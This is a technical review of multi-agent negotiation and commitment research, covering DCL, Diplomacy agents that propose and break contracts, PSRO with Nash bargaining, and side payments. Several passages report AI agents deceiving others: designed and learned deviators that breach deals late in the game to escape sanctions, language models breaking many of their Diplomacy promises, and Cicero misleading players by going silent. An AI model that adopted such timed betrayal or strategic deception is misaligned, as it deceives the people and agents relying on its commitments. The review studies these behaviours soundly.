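- The first multiplies the estimated return from the joint action that took place by the change that would make the agent's decision more likely. Decisions followed by high returns therefore become more frequent.
- The second applies only if all the other agents have committed, so that this agent's decision settles whether there is a deal. It multiplies the plan's advantage over the fallback, Q_i(s, m) − Q_i(s, a), by the change that would move the agent towards committing.

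If the fallback is DD, this advantage is 1 for CC, 2 for a plan in which only the other agent cooperates, and −1 for a plan in which only the agent itself cooperates. The trained agents learned to accept the first two plans and refuse the third.

Proposals are harder to learn than commitments because they affect both the plan and the chance that others accept it. Suppose agent 2 proposes C, agent 1 commits to whatever plan results, and the fallback is DD. If agent 2 commits to half of all plans, agent 1 gets an average of −1.5 from proposing C and −1 from proposing D. If agent 2 has learned to commit to CC 90% of the time and to plans that exploit it only 10% of the time, the averages are −1.1 for C and −1.8 for D, so agent 1 has a selfish reason to propose cooperation.

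The update for the proposal policy has three terms.

- The first multiplies the estimated return by the change that would make the agent's own proposal more likely.
- The second multiplies the same return by the effect of a change in the proposal on the probability of every agent's commitment decision.
- The third considers each agent whose decision would settle whether there is a deal. It multiplies the plan's advantage for the proposer by the effect of a change in the proposal on that decision.

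For the last two terms, the proposer differentiates through the other agents' commitment policies, calculating how their decisions would respond to a small change in its proposal. Actions and yes-or-no decisions are discrete, so they can't be differentiated directly. DCL therefore uses Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces each random choice with a smooth approximation during training.

The formula for V_i suggests that these gradients are biased, although Zhu and colleagues describe them as unbiased. V_i already sums over every possible plan, and the probability that the agents accept a given plan doesn't depend on the proposer's parameters, so the first term alone gives the full gradient on average. The other two terms count the proposal's influence on acceptance again, which gives it more weight than the agent's return justifies. This bias may help the agents find deals.

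### Learning without the other agents' policies

An agent needs a copy of another agent's commitment policy to differentiate through it, and the other agent's owner may not want to share one. In the decentralised version of DCL, each agent instead estimates every other agent's three policies and Q-values. It trains these estimates on the same episodes and with the same update rules that the other agent uses. With ten agents, each has to train 40 functions instead of 4.

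This version keeps the agents' policies private, but not their rewards. To estimate another agent's Q-values, an agent has to observe that agent's returns, which NegoQ does not require. The estimates also rely on all agents learning by the same rule, so they could be wrong if another agent uses a different algorithm.

### A constraint on proposals

Agents that explore too little may settle on DD before they discover that CC is available. To make this less likely, Zhu and colleagues add an incentive-compatible constraint. It requires the proposed plans to be worth at least as much as the fallback, on average, to every agent i:

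Σ_m φ(m | s) Q_i(s, m) ≥ Σ_a π(a | s) Q_i(s, a)

The agents can always satisfy this by proposing what they would do anyway. Let g_j(s) be the left side minus the right side for agent j. Each agent i then adjusts its proposal policy to raise

V_i(s) + λ Σ_j min(0, g_j(s))

The second part is the Lagrange term. An agent that gains from the proposals adds nothing to the sum, and an agent that loses adds its shortfall as a negative number. The multiplier λ weights these shortfalls against agent i's own return. Some methods adjust λ during training, but in DCL it is a fixed input.

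Suppose agent 1 always proposes D, agent 2 always proposes C, and the fallback is DD. The plan would give agent 2 a return of −3 instead of −2. Through the Lagrange term, this shortfall of 1 pushes agent 1 towards proposing C, although agent 1 would gain 2 if agent 2 accepted the plan. If both agents always propose D, the plan equals the fallback and the term is zero. The term discourages lopsided plans, but it can't move the agents away from DD on its own.

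The sum includes every agent's shortfall, so an agent trained with this term is no longer purely self-interested. Zhu and colleagues reply that the constraint doesn't sacrifice anyone's interests, because each agent can still reject a plan that doesn't benefit it.

That answer works well for the plans an agent accepts, but not for the plans it offers. With λ above zero, an agent may stop proposing a lopsided plan that a naive partner would have accepted. The agent loses little if its partner has learned to refuse losing plans, since the term then mostly discourages proposals that would fail anyway. Still, an owner who cares only about their own agent's return could set λ to zero and benefit from the other agents' restraint.

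### Results in small games

The experiments compare DCL with three other methods, using ten random seeds for each. In independent PPO, each agent learns alone with a standard policy-gradient algorithm. In the mediated method, a central program recommends actions to maximise social welfare, and agents can follow them or choose their own. In MOCA, agents learn contracts that transfer reward.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DCL agents learned to propose mutual cooperation and commit to it, for a total payoff of −2. Without an agreement, their probability of cooperating fell to zero. The decentralised version also reached mutual cooperation, but fluctuated more during training. Independent PPO and MOCA quickly settled on mutual defection. The mediated method came second, but a version with constraints to protect the agents' individual interests settled on neither cooperation nor defection. When a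 partner always proposed defection, DCL agents refused the plan and defected too.

The next test used a row of four squares, numbered 0 to 3, with one agent starting at each end. For each square an agent has advanced towards the other end, it gains 1 per step and the other agent loses 2. If both stay at their own ends, each gets 0, which gives the highest possible total. If both advance all the way, each gets 3 − 6 = −3 per step. Over episodes of 16 steps, DCL agents learned to stay at their own ends, while agents trained with the other methods failed to cooperate.

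The comparison with independent PPO mostly shows the value of enforcement, because the independent PPO agents played the original games and could not make commitments. The experiments do not include independent learners in the commitment game. Including them could show how much of the improvement comes from differentiating through other agents' decisions and how much from being able to commit.

Unlike the meeting game, these games don't give the agents opposing preferences between two efficient outcomes. In the meeting game, agent 1 would want to propose A and agent 2 would want to propose B, which combine into a plan worth nothing. The constraint doesn't determine which agent should give way. If the fallback is the mixed equilibrium, both AA and BB satisfy the constraint.

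### High agreement with incomplete cooperation

Zhu and colleagues also tested DCL with the constraint on a public goods game with 2 to 10 agents. Each agent can contribute to a shared pool, which is multiplied by 1.5 and then divided equally. With N agents, each gets back only 1.5/N of what it contributes, so it does better by contributing nothing. The formula printed in the paper omits the division by N, but without it an agent would always do better by contributing, and there would be no dilemma. The table gives averages over five seeds and the welfare that full contribution would produce.

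| Agents | Agreement rate | Social welfare | Full contribution | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 1.0 | 4 hours |
| 3 | 0.994 | 1.491 | 1.5 | 7 hours |
| 5 | 0.996 | 1.989 | 2.5 | 12 hours |
| 10 | 0.991 | 3.659 | 5.0 | 32 hours |

Agreement stayed above 0.99, but five agents missed about 20% of the possible welfare and ten agents missed 27%. The game's incentives can explain this shortfall. With five agents, a welfare of 1.989 is almost exactly what four contributors would produce. Each contributor would get 1.5 × 4/5 − 1 = 0.2, and the free rider would get 1.2. Everyone would get 0 without a deal, so the contributors have a reason to accept. If a second agent stopped contributing, the remaining three would lose 0.1 each and should refuse the plan.

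With ten agents, a plan leaves its contributors better off than no deal only if at least seven agents contribute. Seven contributors would produce a welfare of 3.5, close to the measured 3.659. With two or three agents, a single free rider would leave the contributors with either no gain or a loss, and in these games the agents reached almost full welfare.

The averages fit this explanation, although they don't show what each agent did. Unanimous commitment protects agents from plans worse than the fallback, but an agent can still exploit the others as long as it leaves them a small gain. The incentive-compatible constraint doesn't prevent this either, because no agent falls below the fallback. To protect full cooperation, agents would have to turn down plans that benefit them, and a learner that maximises its return at each step has no reason to.

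### How long a commitment has to last

In some games, every agreement that covers a single step hurts someone. The next experiment repeated the following game for 16 steps.

| | Agent 2: A₁ | Agent 2: A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A₁ | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Agent 1: A₂ | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A₂ is better for each agent whatever the other does, so without a deal they both play A₂ and get 0. The only joint actions with a positive total give one agent 2 and the other −1. The agent that would get −1 should refuse, so the agents cannot agree on anything better than 0 if their commitments last one step.

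A commitment that covers two steps lets them take turns. Suppose agent 1 plays A₁ first and agent 2 plays A₁ next. Their discounted returns are

agent 1: −1 + 2γ

agent 2: 2 − γ

Agent 2 always gains, and agent 1 gains if γ is above 1/2. The experiment used a γ of 0.99, so each pair of steps is worth 0.98 to agent 1, which sacrifices first, and 1.01 to agent 2. Over 16 steps, they would get about 7.3 and 7.5.

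Zhu and colleagues extended DCL with mega-step commitments, in which agents propose and commit to actions for several steps at once. The DCL agents learned to alternate and earned much more than agents trained with other methods.

An agreement has to last until the agent that gives up reward first has received enough in return. If it ends earlier, the agent that has already benefited can refuse to renew it, and a partner that expects this won't go first. The discount factor γ limits how long the return can be delayed. An agent that gives up a reward of 1 now to receive 2 in k steps gains only if γ^k is above 1/2. The later reward therefore has to arrive within 6 steps when γ = 0.9, or within 68 when γ = 0.99.

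Longer commitments are harder to learn because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. Two agents with two actions each have 16 joint plans for two steps and about 4.3 billion for 16 steps. A fixed sequence of actions also can't respond to chance events. This doesn't matter in a game with one state, but a robot that has committed to a route may find it blocked.

If the agents could commit to a public coin toss, they would not need a long commitment in this game. A fair coin that decides who sacrifices at each step gives both agents an expected payoff of 0.5 for any γ. The agents can't propose this deal in the Markov commitment game because each proposal is a single action. Zhu and colleagues suggest extending the proposals to random policies in future work.

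Hughes and colleagues also tried longer contracts in the Gifting game. Agents had six steps to carry out a promised action and lost 1 if they failed. At first, the agents acted at random and often broke their contracts, so they might have learned never to sign one before they learned to keep one. To prevent this, the researchers often chose a random contract for two free agents during training and made each offer it with a probability of at least one half. The agents eventually learned to sign and keep contracts to exchange gifts, but they gave fewer gifts than under contracts that the environment enforced immediately.

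### Agreements built from many small commitments

*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) objects that researchers have tested Markov commitment games mainly on small problems. In the paper's games, each player has a list of things it can promise to do. Two players negotiate at each turn, and nobody can withdraw a promise. The players receive rewards only at the end, according to which goals the promises fulfil. Some goals earn partial reward when partly fulfilled, while others require a complete set of promises.

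The difficulty is judging what a promise is worth before the rest of the agreement exists. Benac and colleagues compared three simple rules in games with ten players and strongly opposed interests. The table shows the total gain over not negotiating in games where players mostly like the goals, mostly dislike them, or have balanced preferences.

| How players value unfinished agreements | Balanced | Mostly dislike | Mostly like |
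|---|---|---|---|
| Count only what the promises so far are worth | 14.5 | 5.7 | 46.9 |
| Assume that good outcomes will happen anyway | −14.5 | 12.4 | −260.5 |
| Assume that others may carry out credible threats | −34.1 | −185.8 | 53.7 |

Each rule was best in one kind of game, and the last two sometimes led to results far worse than no negotiation. The second rule makes players cautious, which helps when most goals are harmful but leads them to turn down promises they need to make when most goals are beneficial. The researchers also built five games from position papers written for a climate negotiation exercise. In these games, the third rule gained 26.6, the first gained 18.9, and the second lost 82.7.

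Standard reinforcement learning did poorly. In balanced games with opposed interests, agents trained with PPO ended up 46 points below the no-negotiation result (standard error 26). The simple rules had full information about the goals, while the learners saw only past games and their final rewards. Benac and colleagues did not test DCL, so it is unclear whether differentiating through the other agents' decisions would help with rewards this sparse.

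### Commitments between language models

Researchers have also tested agreements between language models, which can negotiate in words without training for a particular game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defected in one-shot social dilemmas. Of the four remedies it compared, contracts and mediators were the most effective. A mediator acts for the agents that delegate their decisions to it, and it can be set to cooperate only if all the agents delegate, much like a unanimous commitment.

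In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models negotiate about moves on a 4-by-4 board. Each player needed coloured chips to cross the squares, and the other player held all the chips of one colour. The players could promise to give each other chips for later moves, but they broke 32% of these promises on average. With contracts, they could instead agree before the game which squares each would supply chips for. The program then transferred the chips automatically, and a player that did not have enough chips lost its whole score.

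These contracts raised the average joint reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where only one player could reach the goal alone, the weaker player's reward rose by 68%, while the stronger player's did not change significantly. The stronger player had more bargaining power but did not get better terms from it. All six models dated from 2025 and played only against copies of themselves, so the results may not apply to newer models or pairs of different models.

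The contracts were often incomplete. On boards where both players needed help, each needed two chips from the other, but the average contract covered only about 1.3 squares per player. The players had to make further deals during the game. When the contract was a list of squares, they usually did, and both reached the goal in 79% of games, compared with 61% without a contract.

Another version used the negotiation transcript as the contract, and a separate model decided whether the contract covered each move. These contracts covered about as many squares, but both players reached the goal in only 46% of games. The players proposed half as many further deals, and when they turned one down, they nearly always gave the existing contract as the reason.

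## Finding deals by simulation, and what happens when they are broken

NegoQ agents and Murray and Gordon's planner both go through every joint action at a state, but the board game Diplomacy has far too many for that. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) started with agents that already played the game well without talking, and let them look for deals by simulating a sample of possible next turns. They then stopped enforcing the deals and measured how much agents gained by breaking them.

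### Playing without talking

Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe divided into provinces. Thirty-four provinces are supply centres, and a player wins by owning more than half of them. All players write down their orders at the same time. Two equally strong units that try to enter the same province block each other. But a unit gets through if another unit supports it, and the supporting unit may belong to a different player. Players therefore need one another's help, although only one of them can win.

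*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) estimates from human games that the players have between 10^21 and 10^64 legal joint actions per turn. A computer checking a billion per second would need more than 30,000 years to check 10^21 of them.

Anthony and colleagues trained the silent agents that Kramár and colleagues used. Each has a policy network, which gives the probability of each action in a position, and a value network, which estimates every player's probability of winning from that position. Both networks first imitated human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. An agent chooses its orders using a procedure called Sampled Best Response.

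1. It samples some candidate actions from its own policy.
2. It samples M combinations of actions for the other six players from their policies.
3. It works out the position that follows from each candidate and each combination. Diplomacy has no dice, so the rules determine this position exactly.
4. It averages its estimated probability of winning over the M positions and plays the candidate with the highest average.

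The agent tests all its candidates against the same M combinations, so that no candidate looks better only because it met weaker replies.

Kramár and colleagues froze both networks and added negotiation on top, so the agents do not learn while they negotiate. They reuse the simulations to estimate how likely they are to win if they and another player restrict their actions in a certain way.

### A contract as a pair of restrictions

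A contract between agents i and j is a pair D = (R_i, R_j), where R_i is the set of actions agent i may still take next turn and R_j is the corresponding set for agent j. A contract might forbid one of Red's units from entering Burgundy and require one of Green's to move to Gascony. In the strictest contracts, each set contains a single action, which fixes the orders for all of a player's units.

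To predict how an agent will act under a contract, the simulation removes the forbidden actions from its policy and rescales the rest:

π_i(a | s, R_i) = π_i(a | s) / Σ_a′∈R_i π_i(a′ | s) for a in R_i, and 0 otherwise

If an agent would take three actions with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the contract rules out the first, the other two rise to 60% and 40%.

All seven players use the same networks, so a negotiator can predict its partner's behaviour and estimate its partner's chances unusually well. Unlike a NegoQ agent, it doesn't have to ask its partner for this information. Its estimates would be less reliable with a partner trained by someone else.

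### Offers of peace

In the Mutual Proposal protocol, each pair of agents has only one possible contract, and it takes effect if both propose it. Kramár and colleagues used a peace contract, which forbids each side from moving into a province the other occupies, entering or holding a supply centre the other owns, or helping anyone else do so.

An agent decides whether to offer peace with an algorithm called Restriction Simulation Sampling.

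1. It samples actions for all seven players from their unrestricted policies, M times over, and averages its own probability of winning.
2. It goes back to the same samples and replaces only those actions of its own and its partner's that would break the peace, drawing new ones from the restricted policies.
3. It averages its probability of winning again and offers peace if the second average is higher.

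Reusing the samples removes much of the noise from the comparison, because the other five players do the same thing in both cases. The agent doesn't have to consider its partner's interests, because its partner makes the same calculation for itself and the two make peace only if both expect to gain. The algorithm also assumes that nobody else makes a deal, although an agent can be at peace with several others at once and then has to respect all the restrictions together.

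### One detailed deal at a time

The Propose-Choose protocol allows much more specific deals, in which both sides fix all their orders for the next turn. Each agent may propose one contract to each of the others. It then picks one of the contracts it has sent or received. Two agents have a deal only if they pick the same contract. An agent can also say that it would accept either its own proposal or its partner's. If both agents say so but prefer different contracts, the protocol picks one at random.

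The number of possible contracts between two players is the product of their numbers of legal actions, so the agents again have to sample. The algorithm, Mutually Beneficial Deal Sampling, produces a proposal from agent i to agent j in five steps.

1. Sample many actions for each side from its policy.
2. Rank them by the proposer's probability of winning plus a weighted share of the partner's, and keep the best few for each side. A scaling factor corrects for the fact that one player may be much closer to winning than the other.
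3. Pair every remaining action of agent i with every remaining action of agent j. Ten actions on each side give 100 candidate contracts.
4. Estimate both players' probabilities of winning, u_i and u_j, under each contract, by averaging over sampled actions of the other five.
5. Propose the contract with the highest Nash score, (u_i − q_i)(u_j − q_j), where q_i and q_j are the no-deal baselines.

This is the Nash bargaining solution applied to a sample of deals, with the no-deal baselines as the disagreement point. The algorithm gets a first estimate of the baselines by assuming that each side plays the action that is best for itself.

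Suppose Red has a 20% chance of winning without a deal and Green has 10%. Red has found three candidate deals with Green.

| Deal | Red wins | Green wins | Gains in points | Nash score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32% | 11% | 12 and 1 | 12 |
| B | 26% | 15% | 6 and 5 | 30 |
| C | 22% | 18% | 2 and 8 | 16 |

Deal A gives the two players the highest total, but Green gains almost nothing from it and could easily prefer another partner, so Red proposes deal B.

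The first baselines leave out the deals Green could make with other players. The algorithm therefore simulates negotiations between all pairs of players. In each round, it assumes that every pair would agree on its highest-scoring deal, and moves each player's baseline towards the best deal the player could get from somebody else. It moves the baselines only part of the way each time, because otherwise the predicted partners could keep switching back and forth.

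If a deal with Blue would give Green a 14% chance of winning, Green's baseline rises from 10% towards 14%. At 14%, deal A would leave Green worse off than its alternative. B scores 6 × 1 = 6 and C scores 2 × 4 = 8, so Red proposes C and gives up four points compared with B.

Binmore and colleagues warn against using an outside option this way. In their model, the option would change nothing, because Deal B already gives Green 15%, more than it could get from Blue. But agents in Propose-Choose cannot make counteroffers, and their estimates contain errors. An offer only one point better than Blue's could easily lose, so offering Green more may be worthwhile.

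To choose a partner, each agent first finds the contract with the highest Nash score for each possible partner. It then picks the partner whose contract is best for itself.

### How often negotiators won

Kramár and colleagues first made all deals binding and tested groups of seven agents, with one to six negotiators and the rest silent. They measured win rates over 10,000 games. Negotiators won up to 1.56 times as often as silent agents with peace contracts, and up to 2.49 times as often with Propose-Choose. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, since each had more potential partners.

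The comparison isolates the effect of the deals well, because both groups used the same networks and chose their orders in the same way. For other Diplomacy agents, win rates alone are weaker evidence of how much negotiation helps. Meta's Cicero, for example, negotiates with people in ordinary language and outplays most of them. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) analyzed two dozen games between Cicero and human players, assessed Cicero's tactics and communication separately, and attributed its success mainly to the tactics.

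A higher win rate for negotiators means a lower one for everyone else. Suppose six negotiators play one silent agent, each game has one winner, and each negotiator wins 2.49 times as often as the silent agent. The silent agent then wins 6.3% of games and each negotiator 15.6%. If nobody negotiated, each of the seven would win 14.3%, so each negotiator has gained 1.3 percentage points and the silent agent has lost eight. If the seventh player starts negotiating too, all seven return to 14.3%. The study shows that pairs of agents can find deals that benefit both, but it can't show that negotiation improves the outcome for the whole group, because the total number of wins is fixed.

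In a two-player game, the players cannot gain at a third party's expense. In *Age of LLM* (2026), language models fought two-player wars in which a win was worth 3 points and an agreed peace gave each side 1. They accepted 1 of 14 peace offers and 3 of 46 ceasefire offers.

### Agents that break their deals

Under the rules of Diplomacy, nothing said during negotiation is binding, so Kramár and colleagues built agents that sign contracts exactly as the negotiators do but don't have to keep them.

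A simple deviator chooses its orders as if it had never signed a contract. It may keep a contract by accident, and it ignores what its partner has promised. A conditional deviator assumes that its partner will comply, and breaks the contract whenever the best action overall has a higher estimated value than the best action the contract allows.

Over 10,000 games for each mix of players, simple deviators clearly beat the negotiators, and conditional deviators won two to three times as often as the negotiators. The negotiators had no defence because they kept signing contracts with players that had already broken contracts with them. NegoQ agents have the same weakness.

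### Refusing to deal and retaliating

The study tested two defences. Both kinds of defender act like ordinary negotiators until another player breaks a contract with them, and both react for the rest of the game. A binary negotiator makes no further deals with that player. A sanctioning agent also changes its own objective. Instead of maximising its probability of winning, V_i, it maximises

V_i − αV_j

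where j is the deviator. Kramár and colleagues set α to 1, so that a point taken from the deviator is worth as much as a point gained. Suppose one action gives the sanctioning agent a 15% chance of winning and the deviator 30%, while another gives them 12% and 20%. The scores are −15 and −8, so the agent picks the second action. It gives up three points to cost the deviator ten. The size of the penalty depends on the position, unlike that of a fixed fine.

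Refusing to deal greatly reduced the conditional deviators' advantage, and in some mixes of players the binary negotiators won more often than the deviators. Sanctions worked better. Whenever sanctioning agents outnumbered the deviators, a deviator won much less often than a sanctioning agent. A lone sanctioning agent among six deviators is not protected in this way, so the defence depends on how many players adopt it. It has no downside among players that keep their contracts, because defenders then behave exactly as ordinary negotiators do.

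### Choosing the moment

The conditional deviators were easy to deter in one respect, because they broke contracts for tiny gains early in the game and then faced hostile neighbours for the rest of it. A learned deviator keeps all its contracts until two conditions hold on the same turn, and then behaves like a conditional deviator.

The first condition is that the immediate gain from a breach exceeds a threshold, and the second is that the other players' power to retaliate is below another. The deviator measures that power as the lower of its strongest current partner's probability of winning after the breach and the combined probability of all the remaining players. If the deviator would have 60%, its strongest partner 25% and the others 15%, the measure is 15%. The measure is low when the partner is weak. It is also low when the partner is the deviator's only serious rival, who would be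 trying to stop the deviator anyway.

Kramár and colleagues tried a grid of values for the two thresholds and ran over 40,000 games at each setting, with one deviator against six sanctioning agents. The table gives the results for the best setting under each protocol.

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wins compared with a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
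| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 | 110 |
| Games with a breach that the deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The edge is small enough to be partly luck. If each game is a plain win or loss, 40,000 games give a standard error of about 1.4% for the ratio of win rates, and picking the best of several settings tends to exaggerate the result. It is much clearer that, against opponents that retaliate, the best policy the search found was to keep almost every contract and to cheat, if at all, near the end. The agent waits to breach until its rivals are weak, so its high win rate in games with a breach doesn't show that breaching caused the wins.

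Breaking a deal late leaves the other players fewer turns to retaliate. Human players also tend to keep their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game.

### Why the sanctions might not last

In Murray and Gordon's plans, punishing is in an agent's own interest. The sanctioning agents, by contrast, retaliate only because their designers changed the agents' objective, and they might stop if they could learn.

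In the example above, the punishing agent alone bears the loss of three points, while the deviator's ten lost points go to all the other players, including those that did nothing. Each agent would therefore rather leave the punishing to others. This hardly matters while breaches are rare, because sanctioning agents seldom have to punish anyone. But a well-timed breach seems to bring a small gain, so some of them could learn to cheat. The others would then have to punish more often and lose more by doing so, which would give them more reason to stop. Kramár and colleagues examined these incentives and concluded that a population of sanctioning agents is only near an equilibrium, unlike cooperating agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

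*AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) suggests having the same agents play several games against each other, or using a reputation system to carry information from one game to the next. Either would penalize agents for breaking deals late in a game, which they can now do without penalty.

Reputation could work even without punishment. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) analyses an agent that decides whether to keep a contract before its partner decides whether to sign, and then sticks to that decision. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the partner can foresee the decision, an agent that plans to defect gets no deal and a payoff of −2, while one that plans to cooperate gets −1. The partner needs a basis for its prediction, such as the agent's past conduct or the ability to simulate the agent. The agent must also be able to stick to its plan after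 the partner has signed, when defecting would give it 0 instead of −1.

Sanctions also deter only agents whose behaviour responds to them. Kramár and colleagues tuned the learned deviator's thresholds in games with sanctions, so its policy takes them into account. In *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a study of a simulated society of language models, one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. Its instructions were to create conflict, and it treated a report against it as further conflict. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next offence was one hour of game time.

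### Limits of the design

The agents learned to play before they could negotiate, and their networks did not change afterwards. The value network estimates a player's chance of winning when nobody negotiates, and this estimate may be wrong once everyone makes deals. The policy samples actions that made sense without promises of help, so a move that works only with another player's support may never be among the candidates, even if it would make a good deal possible.

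Every contract covers two players and one turn, so Red can't promise to support Green now in return for support next turn, an exchange that required longer commitments in the previous section. Three players can't sign a joint plan against a fourth either, although in Mutual Proposal they can all make peace with one another. The simulations also require an exact model of the game, and every player must be able to see the whole board.

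### Promises between language models

Language models can make promises that cover more than one turn or more than two players. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had general-purpose models play the full game of Diplomacy, with private messages, without training them for it. A second model identified the promises in the messages, and a third checked them against the next set of orders. Over eight games each, the four models studied broke on average between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi K2) of their promises.

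| Type of promise | Broken |
|---|---|
| Not to interfere | 10–30% |
| Not to attack | 19–49% |
| To join an attack | 60–78% |
| To support a unit | 66–76% |

Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that the models keep promises that require little sacrifice. Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. A player can keep the first two kinds of promise by doing nothing, while the last two require correct orders, and the models often got support orders wrong. The checker counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of these "betrayals" were probably mistakes. The judging models also agreed with each other only moderately.

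A count of broken promises can also miss strategic behaviour, because an agent can mislead others by staying silent without breaking a promise. Cicero stopped sending messages to players it had decided to act against, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

### Nash bargaining during training

The Diplomacy agents use the Nash score to select deals after training. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) uses it to decide which partners an agent trains against. The paper builds on policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that gradually adds policies to a collection.

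1. Start with one policy for each agent.
2. Play the policies against each other and record the average returns in a table.
3. Apply a rule, called a meta-strategy solver, that turns the table into a mixture of policies.
4. Train a new policy for each agent that does as well as possible against the others' part of the mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the collection and return to step 2.

The rule in step 3 could pick a Nash equilibrium, but *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of this field, reports ample evidence that this isn't always the best choice. Policies trained against one equilibrium can fit it too closely and do badly elsewhere. Li and colleagues instead choose the mixture x that maximises

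Σ_i log(u_i(x) − d_i)

The logarithm turns the Nash product into a sum without moving its maximum. If x is a distribution over combinations of policies, the sum has no local maximum below the global one, so small uphill steps lead to the maximum as long as every combination is better than no deal for everyone. In the meeting game with d = (0, 0), the rule would choose AA 75% of the time, so each agent would train against a partner that goes to A with that probability. The mixture is only a training target, and the trained agents may not reproduce it.

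Li and colleagues tested the rule on a version of Colored Trails, a chip-trading game like the one Wyse and colleagues used. Two players each made an offer to a third, which could accept one offer or neither. Li and colleagues measured how far the results were from Pareto efficiency. The Nash rule came closest, and five of the six best rules were based on Nash bargaining.

They then had people play Deal or No Deal for money. Two players divide five to seven items. The items are worth 10 points in total to each player, but neither knows how the other values them. The players alternate offers for up to ten turns and get nothing if they fail to agree. During play, the PSRO agents looked ahead by sampling values that the other player might have. The table gives average points from 547 games between people and agents. Two people playing each other averaged 6.93 points each.

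| Agent | Person's points | Agent's points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 |
| Competitive 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 |
| Cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 |

The independent learner earned the most points for itself and left its partners with less, so an owner who wanted points would have chosen it. Only the fair agent and its human partner reached a combined total comparable to that of two people, and the agent achieved this by leaving the larger share to the person.

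In their search, the fair and cooperative agents both rated each simulated outcome by the Nash product, which multiplies the two players' points, instead of by their own points alone. But neither had trained on mixtures chosen by Nash bargaining. The fair agent's mixtures came from a correlated equilibrium that spreads probability over many policies, and the cooperative agent's mixtures gave every policy equal weight. The study with people therefore supports the Nash product as an objective for search, while the evidence for using it to choose training mixtures comes from Colored Trails.

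Later research on PSRO has moved towards bargaining games with more private information. In *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (2025), each player also has a private outside offer, which it can hint at during the talks and receives if they fail. The method records the order of moves and what each player knew, whereas ordinary PSRO keeps only a table of returns. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) uses this extra detail to choose training targets in which the players' beliefs about each other's values are consistent with the offers made so far. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts PSRO to cases where the agents have only a fixed record of past play and can't try new offers. This record is unlikely to cover every strategy in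 a bargaining game, so the agents have to judge some deals without having seen similar ones.

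## Paying other agents to agree

In some games, the plan with the highest total reward leaves one agent worse off at every step. An example is Cleanup, a grid world often used to study cooperation. Apples grow in an orchard only while a nearby river stays clean, and agents earn reward for eating apples but not for cleaning. With two agents, the best plan may be for one to clean while the other eats. The cleaner would get nothing, so it has no reason to commit to this plan. The agents could take turns, as they did with the longer commitments of Zhu and colleagues, but they would waste time walking between the river and the orchard. Taking turns also doesn't help if only one agent can clean.

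*Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (Kalai and Kalai, 2010) gives a simple example of the problem. In its sacrifice game, agent 1 can act or do nothing. Acting lowers agent 1's reward by 1 and raises agent 2's by 101. Agent 2 has no useful action to offer in return, so without side payments, agent 1 loses under any agreement to act, however long it lasts. But if agent 2 pays agent 1 51 for acting, both gain 50.

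This solution assumes transferable utility, meaning agents can transfer reward to each other one to one. The assumption is reasonable for firms that care about money. But if robots with different owners are rewarded for different things, such as apples and delivered parcels, someone first has to decide how much of one reward is worth a unit of the other.

### The coco value

Any payment between 1 and 101 would leave both agents in the sacrifice game better off. To choose one, Kalai and Kalai propose the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value:

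v_1 = ½ max_a [R_1(a) + R_2(a)] + ½ minimax(R_1 − R_2)

v_2 = ½ max_a [R_1(a) + R_2(a)] − ½ minimax(R_1 − R_2)

The cooperative part gives each agent half of the highest possible total. The competitive part adjusts this equal split if one agent is in a stronger position. It comes from an imaginary zero-sum game in which agent 1 tries to get as far ahead of agent 2 as possible and agent 2 tries to prevent this. The agents calculate the game's value without playing it. This value, minimax(R_1 − R_2), is the lead agent 1 can secure.

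In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector leads by 3, and neither agent leads if both cooperate or both defect. Both would defect in the imaginary game, so its value is 0. In the meeting game, agent 1 leads by 2 if both go to A and trails by 1 if both go to B. Agent 1 would go to A and agent 2 to B, so the value is again 0.

| Game | Highest total | Agent 1's lead | Coco value | What the agents do |
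|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice game | 100 | 0 | 50, 50 | Agent 1 acts and receives 51 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −2 | 0 | −1, −1 | Both cooperate, with no payment |
| Meeting game | 4 | 0 | 2, 2 | Both go to A, and agent 1 pays 1 |

The split is unequal in another of Kalai and Kalai's examples. Two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport and a beach, which is busy only on sunny days. Seller 1 has a perfect weather forecast but earns only $0.20 per hot dog, while seller 2 earns $2. Without an agreement, seller 1 expects to earn $10.30 and seller 2 expects to earn $88. They could earn $182 in total if seller 1 shared its forecast and always took the worse location, but seller 1 would then get only $7 of this.

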